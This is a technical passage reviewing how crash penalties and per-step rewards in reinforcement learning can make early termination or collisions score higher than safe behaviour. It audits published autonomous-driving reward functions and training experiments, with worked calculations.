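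They do not regard every early exit as a mistake. In one of their examples, an agent can travel to a concert in another city by an expensive private jet or by a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so accepting the risk is reasonable. In their finite-penalty model, an agent accepts the penalty and stops if its expected cost of reaching the goal is at least as high as the penalty. For an ascent of Everest, where the climbers could die, they treat the penalty as infinite and maximise the chance of success first. A reward function that favours an early crash is therefore wrong only if its crash penalty is too small to reflect how bad the designer considers a crash.

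Kolobov and colleagues also describe a state in which raising the penalty never makes trying better than giving up. Its only action reaches the goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and a dead end otherwise. With a dead-end penalty $P$, the action costs $\epsilon(P+1)$, so trying has an expected cost of

$$\epsilon(P+1) + (1-\epsilon)P = P + \epsilon,$$

which always exceeds $P$. However, this depends on a cost that grows with the penalty. If the action has a fixed cost $k$, trying is better whenever $P > k/\epsilon$. This is the formula from the start of this section with $1-q = \epsilon$ and no goal reward. A fixed cost can therefore require a very large penalty, but not an infinite one.

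Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are, as long as those rewards stay within fixed limits. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible. Their bounds on it use two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all policies that are certain to end it. The controllability $\kappa$ (written $C$ in the paper) is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state. An earlier version of the theory gave the reward for unsafe states as

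$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The penalty is the same number without its minus sign.

The second term comes from weighing task reward against risk. Any policy less safe than the safest one has a crash probability at least $\kappa$ higher, so its expected crash penalty is at least $\kappa P$ larger. Its advantage in task reward is at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$. Once $\kappa P$ exceeds this bound, the less safe policy must have a lower expected return than the safest one.

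The simplest example is a chain of four states. From the start, the agent can move to an unsafe state in one step, or to a middle state and from there to the goal. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, and entering the unsafe state incurs a penalty instead. If moves are deterministic, reaching the goal returns −2. With a penalty of 1, entering the unsafe state returns −1 and is the best choice, but the goal is better once the penalty exceeds 2. With $D = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and rewards from −1 to 0, the formula gives the same threshold, $\bar R_{\min} = -2$.

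The highest reward in this calculation is the zero the agent receives after the episode ends. Counting only the ordinary moves would make both limits −1, and the formula would then give a penalty of 1, which is too small.

The earlier version also claimed that the formula was exact. Part (i) of its Theorem 1 states that rewards below $\bar R_{\min}$ make the optimal policy safe for all task rewards. Part (ii) states that rewards above it make the optimal policy unsafe, again "for all R". Part (ii) fails in a one-step example where an agent chooses between a safe exit worth 0, a safe exit worth −1 and an unsafe exit worth −0.5. Both $D$ and $\kappa$ are 1, so $\bar R_{\min}$ is −1. The unsafe exit is worth more than that, but the optimal policy still takes the safe exit worth 0.

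Changing "for all R" to "for some R" would make part (ii) true in this example but not in general. Suppose the first move towards the goal in the four-state chain lands in the unsafe state half the time. Then $D$ is 1.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the formula gives a required penalty of 3. But trying for the goal returns $-1 - P/2$, so it beats the unsafe move at any penalty above 2. Other task rewards between −1 and 0 would not make a higher penalty necessary, because every ordinary move in the example already has the lowest reward.

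The 2024 version replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound. It also states that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

The formula remains useful for finding a sufficient penalty, but that penalty can be far larger than necessary. Without discounting, the delivery robot's rewards run from −0.1 to 49.9. If an episode can last 3,000 steps and chance plays no part, the formula gives a penalty of 150,000, although 250 is enough for a five-minute delivery. If the smallest difference in crash probability between two policies is 1%, the formula gives 15 million.

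Thomas and colleagues outline how to extend their lemma to stochastic environments, but two of the conditions they give conflict. An action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of a later crash below $p$. After any other action, a crash must follow within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The bound works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, yet they state that $q$ can't exceed $p$. These conditions can't both hold, because $\gamma^H$ is at most 1.

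The bound can still apply if no action has a crash probability near the line between safe and unsafe. Suppose every safe action keeps the crash probability below 1%, and every other action leads to a crash within ten steps at least half the time. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is then about 2.24 per step, or 224 as a one-time penalty. This is about twice the bound when outcomes are deterministic. Actions in ordinary driving rarely fall into two such distinct groups, because a little more speed or a slightly smaller gap raises the risk only a little.

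### What the theorems take for granted

The results from Thomas and colleagues, Massiani and colleagues, and the Minmax theory all depend on quantities that an engineer may not know. Each requires knowing limits on the task rewards. The first two also require the longest possible delay between a fatal mistake and the crash, and the Minmax formula requires the diameter and controllability of the whole environment. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their formula are often hard to obtain.

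One way around this is to estimate the penalty during training. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards it has seen so far. Its planning horizon should ideally exceed the unknown $H^*$, but they chose ten steps because that worked slightly better than five. In Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues' *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), the agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as its penalty. Either method can set the penalty too low if the agent hasn't yet encountered the conditions that require a larger one. For example, a delivery robot that has never been in a traffic jam has no data on how much penalty accumulates during a long wait.

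The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training may not produce. Thomas and colleagues partly address this by letting the agent plan with an imperfect model that predicts a set of possible next states. If that set always includes the true next state, the agent can calculate a lower bound on the value of each action. Whenever some action's lower bound is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest lower bound is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action's lower bound reaches this threshold, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

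When a neural network changes its value estimate for one state, it usually changes its estimates for similar states too, so a large crash penalty can also lower the estimated value of safe states near dangerous ones. Massiani and colleagues' proof requires the values inside the viability kernel to be independent of those outside it. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a neural network controller.

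Some popular algorithms maximize the return plus a bonus for choosing actions at random, which keeps the agent exploring. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the crash-free solution exactly, because every action keeps some probability. But above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the crash-free solution. An engineer can therefore train with the bonus and have the finished system always take the most likely action.

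If the system keeps choosing at random, even a small chance of a fatal action at each step adds up over a long trip. With two actions, the odds of choosing the worse one are $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. To keep the total risk below 1% over 3,000 steps that each offer a fatal action, $\Delta$ must be at least about 12.6 times $\alpha$. Thomas and colleagues built their algorithm on soft actor-critic, which uses this kind of bonus, so the policy it trains towards is not quite the one in their lemma.

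## Audits of published reward functions for driving

Applying the theorems requires quantities that few designers know, but anyone can add up the rewards that a published reward function gives along a few imagined trips. Knox and colleagues did this for research on autonomous driving. They collected 19 papers, made up of every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten arbitrarily for close study and asked the papers' authors for missing details. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test.

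### Two tests

Nearly everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. A reward function fails the first test if it gives the crash the higher return, and seven of the nine failed.

The second test adds a completed trip and calculates the indifference point $p$ from the three returns:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{completed}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

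Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross an intersection. Their reward function deducts 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 point for getting across. If a crossing takes 4 seconds, a completed trip returns 0.8 and a crash halfway −10.1. A car that stays parked until the 20-second time limit returns −1. The indifference point is therefore

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835,$$

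so driving scores as well as parking even if about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, this comes to one collision every 0.11 km.

The strictest of the nine reward functions is from LeTS-Drive (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), a system that drives through crowds of pedestrians. The function's indifference point is 0.962, or one crash in 26 trips and one collision every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying their estimate for all American drivers of that age by 37. The LeTS-Drive reward function would rank driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

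The comparison with human drivers is rough, because the human rates count only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator can register every contact. The two strictest reward functions also come from tasks with trips of only 20 and 40 metres through places where collisions are likely, and these tasks look worse when crashes are counted per kilometre instead of per trip. But few passengers would accept even one crash in 26 trips, and these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

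To calculate the returns, Knox and colleagues assumed that a good drive incurs no avoidable penalties and earns the highest plausible rewards, and they set the route length to 1 km where they had no better information. They left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Applying each paper's own discount factor doesn't change which of the nine reward functions fail the first test.

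One argument against demanding a stricter reward function is that a car crashes often early in training, so a large collision penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for training depends on how well the car currently drives, but the task itself stays the same. They suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well.

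### Why a crash outranks a parked car

All nine reward functions rank the completed trip first, so none of them makes crashing the best outcome of an ordinary, unobstructed drive. The other seven come from these papers:

- Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), on driving through a roundabout;
- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), on city driving with a separate motion planner;
- Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), who introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator;
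- Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), on CIRL, a system that learns from human driving first and from reward afterwards;
- Min, Kim and Huh (2019), on motorway driving;
- Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020), on city driving with traffic lights;
- Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), on a racing game.

| Reward function | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Standing still, per second |
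|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | −31 | −2,342 | −120 | −1 |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 | −1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 550 | 175 | −3,711 | −10.2 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | 0 |
| Liang and colleagues | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Min and colleagues | 1,354 | 667 | 0 | cannot stop |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1,200 | 599 | 25 | 2.5 |
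| Jaritz and colleagues | 1,065,960 | 532,980 | 0 | 0 |

Two rows correct errors in the figures from Knox and colleagues' journal version, neither of which changes a ranking. The journal version gives −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. Including that part gives about −2,342, the only value that fits the published indifference point of 0.9617. With −515.71, the indifference point would be about 0.82. The journal version also gives returns of 674 and 1,358 for Min and colleagues, but the terms listed add up to 667 and 1,354.

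In six of the seven failures, the reward for speed or distance is enough to put the crash above the parked car. Removing every penalty for standing still would not change the result. The collision penalties are tiny next to what the car earns by driving:

- In CIRL, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points per step of 0.1 seconds, and hitting a pedestrian costs 100. The car earns that back in less than 0.2 seconds.
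- Toromanoff and colleagues give up to 1 point per step of 0.1 seconds and deduct 1 for a crash.
- Min and colleagues deduct 10 points for a collision. At top speed the car earns this in ten steps, or a third of a second at 30 steps per second.
- Dosovitskiy and colleagues give 1 point per metre and deduct 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Most of the cost of the crash is the 2 points that Knox and colleagues deduct for leaving the lane.
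- Jaritz and colleagues have no collision penalty. Knox and colleagues point out that real-world safety standards don't apply to a racing game.

These six reward functions have the second fault described earlier, in which accumulated progress rewards make a crash affordable.

Chen and colleagues' reward function would fail even without its reward for speed. The crash would then return −23.5, with 12.5 points lost for time, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane. Parking for the full 50 seconds would still return −50. The completed trip would return −25, slightly less than the crash, because the function gives no reward for arriving. The speed reward therefore helps offset the crash's penalties, but it also ensures that the completed trip has the highest return.

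The seventh failure, in Wang and colleagues' reward function, does depend on accumulated penalties. Each second, the function deducts the difference between the car's actual speed and its target speed in metres per second. At a target of 60 km/h, a parked car loses 16.7 points per second for the speed difference and 1 more for covering no distance. It also gains 7.5 points per second because no other vehicle is near, so its net loss is 10.2 points per second. Without the speed penalty, parking for the full six minutes would return about 2,290 points, far more than the 175 for the crash.

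This result depends on the assumption that the target speed stays at 60 km/h. In Wang and colleagues' system, the agent raises or lowers the target speed by a fixed percentage. If it parked and brought the target below about 21 km/h, parking would score higher than the halfway crash, and the reward function would pass the first test. With a target near zero, parking would score about four times as much as completing the trip, so the agent would have an incentive never to arrive. Knox and colleagues expected that other reasonable assumptions would not change their qualitative results, but assuming a lower target speed could change this one.

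### How long a wait costs as much as a collision

Neither test compares a crash with a long delay, the case in which accumulated per-step penalties matter most. The last column of the table allows that comparison.

Chen and colleagues' reward function deducts 0.1 points every 0.1 seconds and 10 points for a collision. Without discounting, a car loses as many points by standing still for ten seconds as it does for a collision. With discounting, this takes about 11.5 seconds. Episodes last up to 50 seconds, and a car that stands still for a full episode loses 50 points, or 28.6 after discounting, which is still almost three times the collision penalty.

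A crash scores higher than waiting only if the car stays blocked for almost the whole remaining episode. At 5 metres per second the car gains a net 49 points per second, so one second of driving makes up for 49 seconds of waiting. A car that can pull away in time should therefore wait. But a car that hasn't yet learned to find a gap in roundabout traffic may never pull away, and then the collision can score higher.

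Leaving the lane also ends the episode, and its penalty is smaller than the one for a collision: 1 point, the same as for one second at a standstill. If the penalties for waiting become too large, a learning program would score higher by swerving out of its lane than by hitting another car. A low collision count therefore doesn't prove that a reward function is sound, because the early exits may appear in the results as lane departures.

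Wang and colleagues' reward function deducts 50 points for a collision, about as much as a car loses by standing still for five seconds. A car waiting in a queue loses points faster because it also misses most of the reward for keeping its distance. With another car directly in front, 7 metres away from centre to centre, a stationary car loses about 16.3 points per second, which matches the collision penalty in about three seconds. The function also deducts 50 points for running out of time, so a car that won't arrive in time loses 50 points even if it avoids a collision.

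The goal reward and the rewards along the way make somewhat longer waits worthwhile. If a clear one-minute drive lies beyond the queue, then with the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step of about one second, colliding at once scores higher than waiting more than about 25 seconds. Running a red light ends the episode with a penalty of only 10 points. On an otherwise empty road, it scores higher than stopping if the light stays red for more than about 34 seconds. These figures again assume that the agent keeps its target speed at 60 km/h.

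LeTS-Drive is much safer in this respect. Its reward function deducts 1 point per second and $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second. The collision penalty is therefore at least 500 points, equal to 500 seconds of waiting, while episodes stop after 120 seconds. At the system's average speed of 1.35 metres per second, the penalty equals about 39 minutes of waiting.

*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) describes a revised system that keeps the collision penalty but replaces the penalty of 0.1 points per step with one that depends on speed. The new penalty is zero at the maximum speed of 6 metres per second and rises to 4 points per step at a standstill. The mildest collision penalty, 500 points, now equals 125 steps of standing still, compared with 5,000 before. That is 12.5 seconds at the original step length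 of 0.1 seconds. Discounting could still prevent the fault, because with a discount factor below 0.992 the penalties for standing still can never add up to 500.

Cai and Hsu also say that large collision penalties make estimated values change so sharply near a collision that a neural network has trouble learning them. They therefore had the network learn the value of collisions separately from the value of efficiency and smoothness, and added the two. This makes large penalties easier to learn and gives an engineer separate totals to compare.

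The break-even formula gives $(10 + 1)/0.01 = 1{,}100$ steps, or 220 seconds, for Isele and colleagues' intersection. Their episodes last at most 20 seconds, or 60 if something blocks the car's view. Discounting by 0.99 per step also keeps the accumulated penalty below 1 point, so the penalty for waiting is always smaller than the penalty for a collision.

Under a per-step penalty, a longer wait can raise the crash rate at which driving scores as well as parking, even when the wait is far below the break-even length. If Isele and colleagues' car stays parked for 60 seconds instead of 20, its undiscounted return falls from −1 to −3. With the other two returns unchanged, the indifference point drops from a success probability of 0.835 to 0.651, so driving scores as well as parking even if one trip in three ends in a crash. At 202 seconds, parking would return −10.1, the same as a certain crash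 halfway. Because the effect grows gradually, a test with short waits may miss it.

Toromanoff and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving the highest reward for driving at a desired speed that changes with traffic lights and obstacles. When that speed is zero at a red light, a stationary car receives the maximum reward. Calculating the desired speed requires information available only in the simulator, but the calculation is needed only during training. The reward function still fails the first test, because the penalty for a crash is no larger than the reward for one step of good driving.

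### Later reward functions

Several later projects in CARLA use a reward function that deducts 200 points for a collision. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's roundabout paper, although Knox and colleagues list a collision penalty of 10 for that paper. Both versions also deduct a constant 0.1 points per step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, these deductions add up to the smaller collision penalty after 10 seconds and the larger one after 200.

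*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Mu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar reward function, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. An agent that stands still for a whole episode loses 100 points, half the penalty for a collision. After discounting by 0.99 per step, the loss is at most 10 points, so the constant penalty alone can't make a collision better than waiting.

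The progress fault remains. The car earns 1 point per step for each metre per second of speed, up to a desired speed of 8 metres per second. At that speed, it gains 7.9 points per step after the constant penalty, enough to offset the collision penalty in about 2.5 seconds. A car that drives at this speed for 500 steps and then crashes gets a return of about 3,750, while a parked car gets −100. This reward function would fail Knox and colleagues' first test by a wide margin.

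Gao and colleagues also deduct 10 points per step if the car is within 8 metres of the vehicle in front and isn't braking hard. Two seconds of this add up to the same penalty as a collision. But the car can stop the penalty at any time by braking, so it doesn't have to crash to escape it. They kept the penalty for leaving the lane small because too large a penalty tends to make the car stand still until the episode ends. As in the roundabout task, leaving the lane ends the episode with a penalty of a few points.

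Their results show that a collision rate is weak evidence about a reward function. They trained several agents with the same reward function and tested each in 100 episodes. One agent, trained with the standard algorithm soft actor-critic, collided in 8% of episodes, left its lane in 33% and failed to make enough progress in 41%. Another, trained with DreamerV2, which learns from imagined trajectories, collided in 29%, left its lane in 19% and almost always made enough progress. The reward function ranks outcomes the same way for both agents, so the differences come from how they learned.

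The penalties that Tang and colleagues added for dangerous situations can make a collision attractive. Their reward function deducts 200 points on every step in which the time to collision with a vehicle ahead is below a safety threshold, and two such steps lose the agent twice as many points as a collision.

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second when a stationary vehicle appears 4.5 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in one second, after 4 metres. With steps of 0.1 seconds and any threshold of at least one second, the car incurs the penalty on nine steps and loses 1,800 points. If it doesn't brake, it hits the vehicle during the sixth step, losing 1,000 points for the first five steps and 200 for the collision. The emergency stop therefore scores 600 points lower than the crash.

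This ranking can reverse if the road clears, because the car can earn back the 600 points with about eight seconds of driving. But with a discount factor of 0.99, all its future driving is worth less than 800 points, so the emergency stop scores higher only if the car can drive on within a second or two. Discounting makes the crash more attractive here because the penalties for avoiding it come before the rewards for surviving.

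CIRL already had a penalty of this kind. It deducts 100 points for each 0.1-second step on the sidewalk or in the opposite lane, but only 50 for hitting a tree or pole. A car moving along the sidewalk at 20 km/h earns 20 points per step for its speed. With CIRL's discount factor of 0.9, such a car scores higher by hitting a pole at once than by returning to the road if the return takes four steps or more.

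Tang and colleagues' results show no sign that their agent learned to crash early. On random routes through the training map, the agent completed 24% of its steps before the new penalties and 38% with them. On three other maps, the share rose from 16% to 49%, 23% to 39% and 30% to 63%. The average distance driven fell by more than half on two of those maps, so the agent probably drove more slowly or waited more. The evidence is limited because each evaluation covered only ten episodes and the paper reports no separate collision rate. The results suggest the agent mostly avoided the penalties by keeping its distance, so emergency stops may have been too rare to affect what it learned.

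Both faults therefore persist in newer reward functions, though in different forms. The larger collision penalty in the CARLA projects makes a long wait less likely to score worse than a crash, but progress rewards still outweigh that penalty within seconds. SceneFactory, the 2026 simulator described earlier, penalizes idling, so the waiting problem has not disappeared.

### Missing step lengths and termination rules

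Readers can rarely make these calculations from a paper alone. Knox and colleagues found a complete description of the reward function only in the CIRL paper. They suspect that incomplete descriptions correlate with design faults, but haven't tested this. CIRL's reward function failed their first test, so a complete description makes faults easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

Whether a reward function has this fault can depend on how often the discount factor is applied. Chen and colleagues' simulator adds up rewards every 0.1 seconds, but their agent chooses an action and applies the discount factor only every 0.4 seconds. A reader who assumed discounting every 0.1 seconds would calculate that the total penalty for standing still could never exceed 10 points, the same as the collision penalty, and would wrongly conclude that a collision could never score higher than waiting. With the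 actual interval of 0.4 seconds, the limit is 40 points, four times the collision penalty.

The motorway paper's first author didn't know how much simulated time a step covered and no longer had the length of the route. Knox and colleagues therefore assumed 30 steps per second and a route of 1 km. At that rate, a car at top speed earns back the collision penalty in a third of a second. At 10 steps per second, it would need one second.

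Termination rules matter just as much. Knox and colleagues rarely learned whether the software treated a time-out as a termination or a truncation, though they suspect that most projects handled it correctly. LeTS-Drive instead excluded the whole trajectory from updates to the value estimates if an episode reached 120 seconds. This made the estimates somewhat too optimistic, because they left out the trips with the largest accumulated time penalties.

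Tang and colleagues leave two such points open. The main text of their paper applies a penalty of 50 points per step to a short time to collision at the side, but the appendix applies it to abrupt steering. They also write that an episode ends when the number of collisions "exceeds one". Taken literally, this means a first collision doesn't end the episode, so the car can't use it to escape further penalties. If the rule means that any collision ends the episode, the car can escape them by crashing, as in the emergency-stop example.

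## Training experiments that vary the crash penalty or the per-step reward

Adding up rewards shows which outcome has the highest total, but not whether an agent will find that outcome in training. To test whether accumulated step penalties lead an agent to crash, an experiment must change only the balance between the step penalties and the crash penalty, and the agent must have no other reason to crash. Few of the experiments below meet both conditions. In most of them, the agent earns rewards for progress or can save time by passing close to a danger, so a low crash penalty can cause crashes even if step penalties don't contribute.

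### A pendulum that only accumulates costs

The pendulum experiment by Hämäläinen and colleagues comes closest, because every term in its score is a penalty. At each step, the controller loses the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, in radians, plus the square of the torque it applies. A pendulum hanging straight down therefore loses about 9.9 points per step. They averaged the penalty for each controller setting over 10 episodes with different starting angles, and compared fixed-length episodes with episodes that ended once the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees).

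Ending episodes early removed the false optimum in which the pendulum hangs down without effort, because episodes stopped before the pendulum got there. It also created the false optimum described earlier, in which the controller pushes the pendulum past the limit to stop the per-step penalties. Adding a survival bonus to every step before termination removed that one too. Only the bonus had changed, so this experiment does isolate the effect of accumulated penalties. Hämäläinen and colleagues, who ran it, recommend a penalty on the final step as an alternative to the bonus.

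It shows where a search can get stuck but doesn't measure how often that happens. Hämäläinen and colleagues also used a search algorithm to look directly for the best sequence of torques, and termination made little difference for the pendulum. This may be because the pendulum started upright in those runs, so an agent that applied no torque incurred no penalties and had none to escape by ending the episode.

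*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* may show the same effect in a trained robot arm, which reached a 100% collision rate in preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode. In the final version of the task, the arm can pass through obstacles, and it loses 0.05 points per step and 0.2 for each step inside an obstacle. If the preliminary runs used the same values, the penalty for a collision was only as large as the penalty for four ordinary steps, not counting the forfeited goal reward. But letting the arm pass through obstacles also gave it a shorter route to the goal and more chances to reach it, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated penalties.

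### A grid with lava

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the crash penalty in a small grid where an agent has to get around a wall and avoid a lava square to reach a goal. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 at the goal, and a random action replaces its chosen one a quarter of the time. They tried lava penalties from 0 to 5 points and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

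With small penalties, the agent learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early by entering the lava, while large penalties made it take longer to learn. The results don't give one best penalty, because a designer has to weigh safety against training time.

The break-even length for this task is $(P+1)/0.1$ steps, which is 10 steps if the lava has no penalty and 60 if the penalty is 5. With a small penalty, entering the lava can therefore score higher than a long walk to the goal. But the agent also starts next to the lava, so it will sometimes slip in by accident if it takes a short route along the edge, and a small penalty makes that risk worth taking. Either behavior would produce short episodes that end in the lava.

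Without the random slips, a fully trained agent would enter the lava only on purpose, so deliberate entries would not be mixed with accidental ones. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran the task without slips, but only with a penalty that the agent estimated itself. A fairly small penalty was then enough to minimize failures.

The four-state chain from the section on theorems isolates the step penalties because it has no goal reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty and how reliably moves worked, and calculated the optimal policies instead of training an agent by trial and error. When a move fails in the middle state, the agent stays there and loses another point, which makes the unsafe exit more attractive. If a quarter of moves fail, the penalty needed to make the goal the better choice rises from 2 to about 2.3.

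When the agent estimated the penalty from the gap between its highest and lowest state values, the penalty settled at a higher level if slips were more frequent. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that from the worst state the agent crashes with probability $q$ and loses $a$ points in other ways. Its value is then about $-a - qP$, and if the best state is worth $V_{\max}$, the penalty stops growing at

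$$P = V_{\max} + a + qP, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{V_{\max} + a}{1-q}.$$

This divides by $1-q$, as does the formula for trips that may fail. The algorithm keeps the lowest value it has ever estimated, so the penalty can never fall. An agent that crashes almost every time early in training may therefore end up with a much larger penalty than it needs later.

### Walking robots without a survival bonus

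Thomas and colleagues tested the penalty from their lemma on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant, a humanoid and a cheetah that must keep its head off the ground. Each robot earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for effort, and a fall ends the episode. The standard versions of the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks also include a survival bonus, which Thomas and colleagues removed because it already rewards the robot for staying upright.

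Thomas and colleagues compared three versions of the same learning algorithm, with five runs each. One had no penalty for falling, one had the survival bonus restored, and one used the computed penalty. The version without a penalty learned quickly but fell more often. The paper plots the results for the restored bonus but doesn't discuss them separately.

In a task without a time limit, a survival bonus and a crash penalty can create the same incentive. A bonus of $b$ on every step before a fall differs only by a constant from a penalty of $b$ on every step after it. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, those per-step penalties add up to a one-time penalty of $100b$. A survival bonus and a computed penalty therefore protect the robot equally well if they are equally large after this conversion.

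Thomas and colleagues also tested several fixed penalties instead of computing the penalty. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer falls but slower gains in reward. The lava grid experiment showed the same trade-off, although the two experiments used very different learning algorithms.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of accumulated penalties. Once a robot walks well, it earns more than it loses at each step, so falling forfeits reward. Early in training, before it can walk, it earns almost nothing and is still penalized for effort, so falling could briefly be worthwhile. But most of the extra falls could equally well come from running too fast, which earns more reward and makes a fall more likely.

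### Limiting crashes instead of penalizing them

Constrained methods replace the crash penalty with a limit on how often the agent may crash. The best policy is then the one with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. Lagrangian methods enforce the limit by adding a weight $\lambda$ and maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[K] - d\big),$$

where $G$ is the return without any crash penalty, $K$ is the number of crashes in an episode and $d$ is the limit. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the agent crashes too often and lowers it when the agent has room to spare. The weight works like a crash penalty, but the designer only has to choose an acceptable crash rate, and training finds the penalty that produces it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) works towards the same goal differently. It changes the policy only slightly at each update and looks for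 changes that keep the expected number of crashes within the limit.

A constraint limits early crashes but doesn't remove the incentive for them. Without a crash penalty, the delivery robot from the earlier sections scores 0 for an immediate crash and −250 for a five-minute delivery. If the constraint allows crashes on 1% of trips and the robot crashes by accident on fewer, it scores highest by crashing deliberately until it reaches 1%. If the trips vary in length, it gains most by crashing on the longest ones. To make delivering as good as crashing on a five-minute trip, $\lambda$ has to reach 250, the same value the break-even formula gives for the crash penalty.

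Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their estimated penalty with both kinds of constrained method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot earned reward for approaching and reaching a goal, and the episode ended if it touched a hazard. They did 10 runs with each of four methods: TRPO alone, a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small; TRPO with the estimated penalty; TRPO with a Lagrangian constraint; and CPO. Both constrained methods had a limit of zero.

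TRPO alone and the two constrained methods earned high returns but kept hitting hazards. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns. In a simpler task with one large hazard, random disturbances to the robot's actions had little effect on its failure rate, averaged over five runs.

This comparison tests the progress fault, because the robot receives no step penalty that it could escape by crashing. It doesn't prove that a constraint is weaker than a penalty, because the Lagrangian method may have raised $\lambda$ too slowly for the length of training. With a limit of zero, the number of crashes can never fall below the limit, so $\lambda$ can only rise.

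Nangue Tasse and colleagues also ran the task with a limit of 25, the value in the original Safety Gym benchmarks, where episodes continue after a collision. If each collision counts as 1 and ends the episode, the total can never exceed 1, so a limit of 25 has no effect.

Constrained methods also have settings to tune. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments with the walking robots, the best value for one setting of a Lagrangian method was 1,000 for the hopper and the cheetah but 1 for the ant and the humanoid. Their computed penalty needed little tuning, and it led to far fewer falls than the Lagrangian method and three other safety methods, with similar or better returns. Part of that advantage probably came from the learned model of the environment, which the other safety methods didn't have.

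### Agents that stand still or learn slowly

A large crash penalty can teach an agent to avoid the task itself as well as crashes. Cai and Hsu observed this with the revised LeTS-Drive reward function, which penalizes both collisions and slow driving. They used soft actor-critic and 300,000 data points to train a car in a dense simulated crowd. The car learned to drive very cautiously and slowly, with few near misses. They explain that it collided so often early in training that it rarely experienced the benefit of driving faster.

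The reward function alone didn't cause this caution. Cai and Hsu trained a second network with the same algorithm and reward function, but on trips driven by a planner that could already handle the crowd. This network became too aggressive. Its training data included plenty of fast, successful driving, but it hadn't learned to avoid collisions well enough.

In these experiments, episodes ended when the car left the map. A collision didn't stop the penalties for slow driving, so crashing early didn't help the car avoid them. In a task that ends at the first collision, a similar penalty could lead an agent to crash early.

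Some agents start out cautious and become faster later. Cai and Hsu's two best planners first reduced near misses by slowing down, then gradually sped up while keeping near misses rare. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behavior of trained agents, describes a training run that began the same way on a simulated multi-lane road. During the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the score had reached 0.85. The agent then began to speed up and collided more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the collisions took away. This is the progress fault again, and an engineer who stopped training at four million steps would have missed it.

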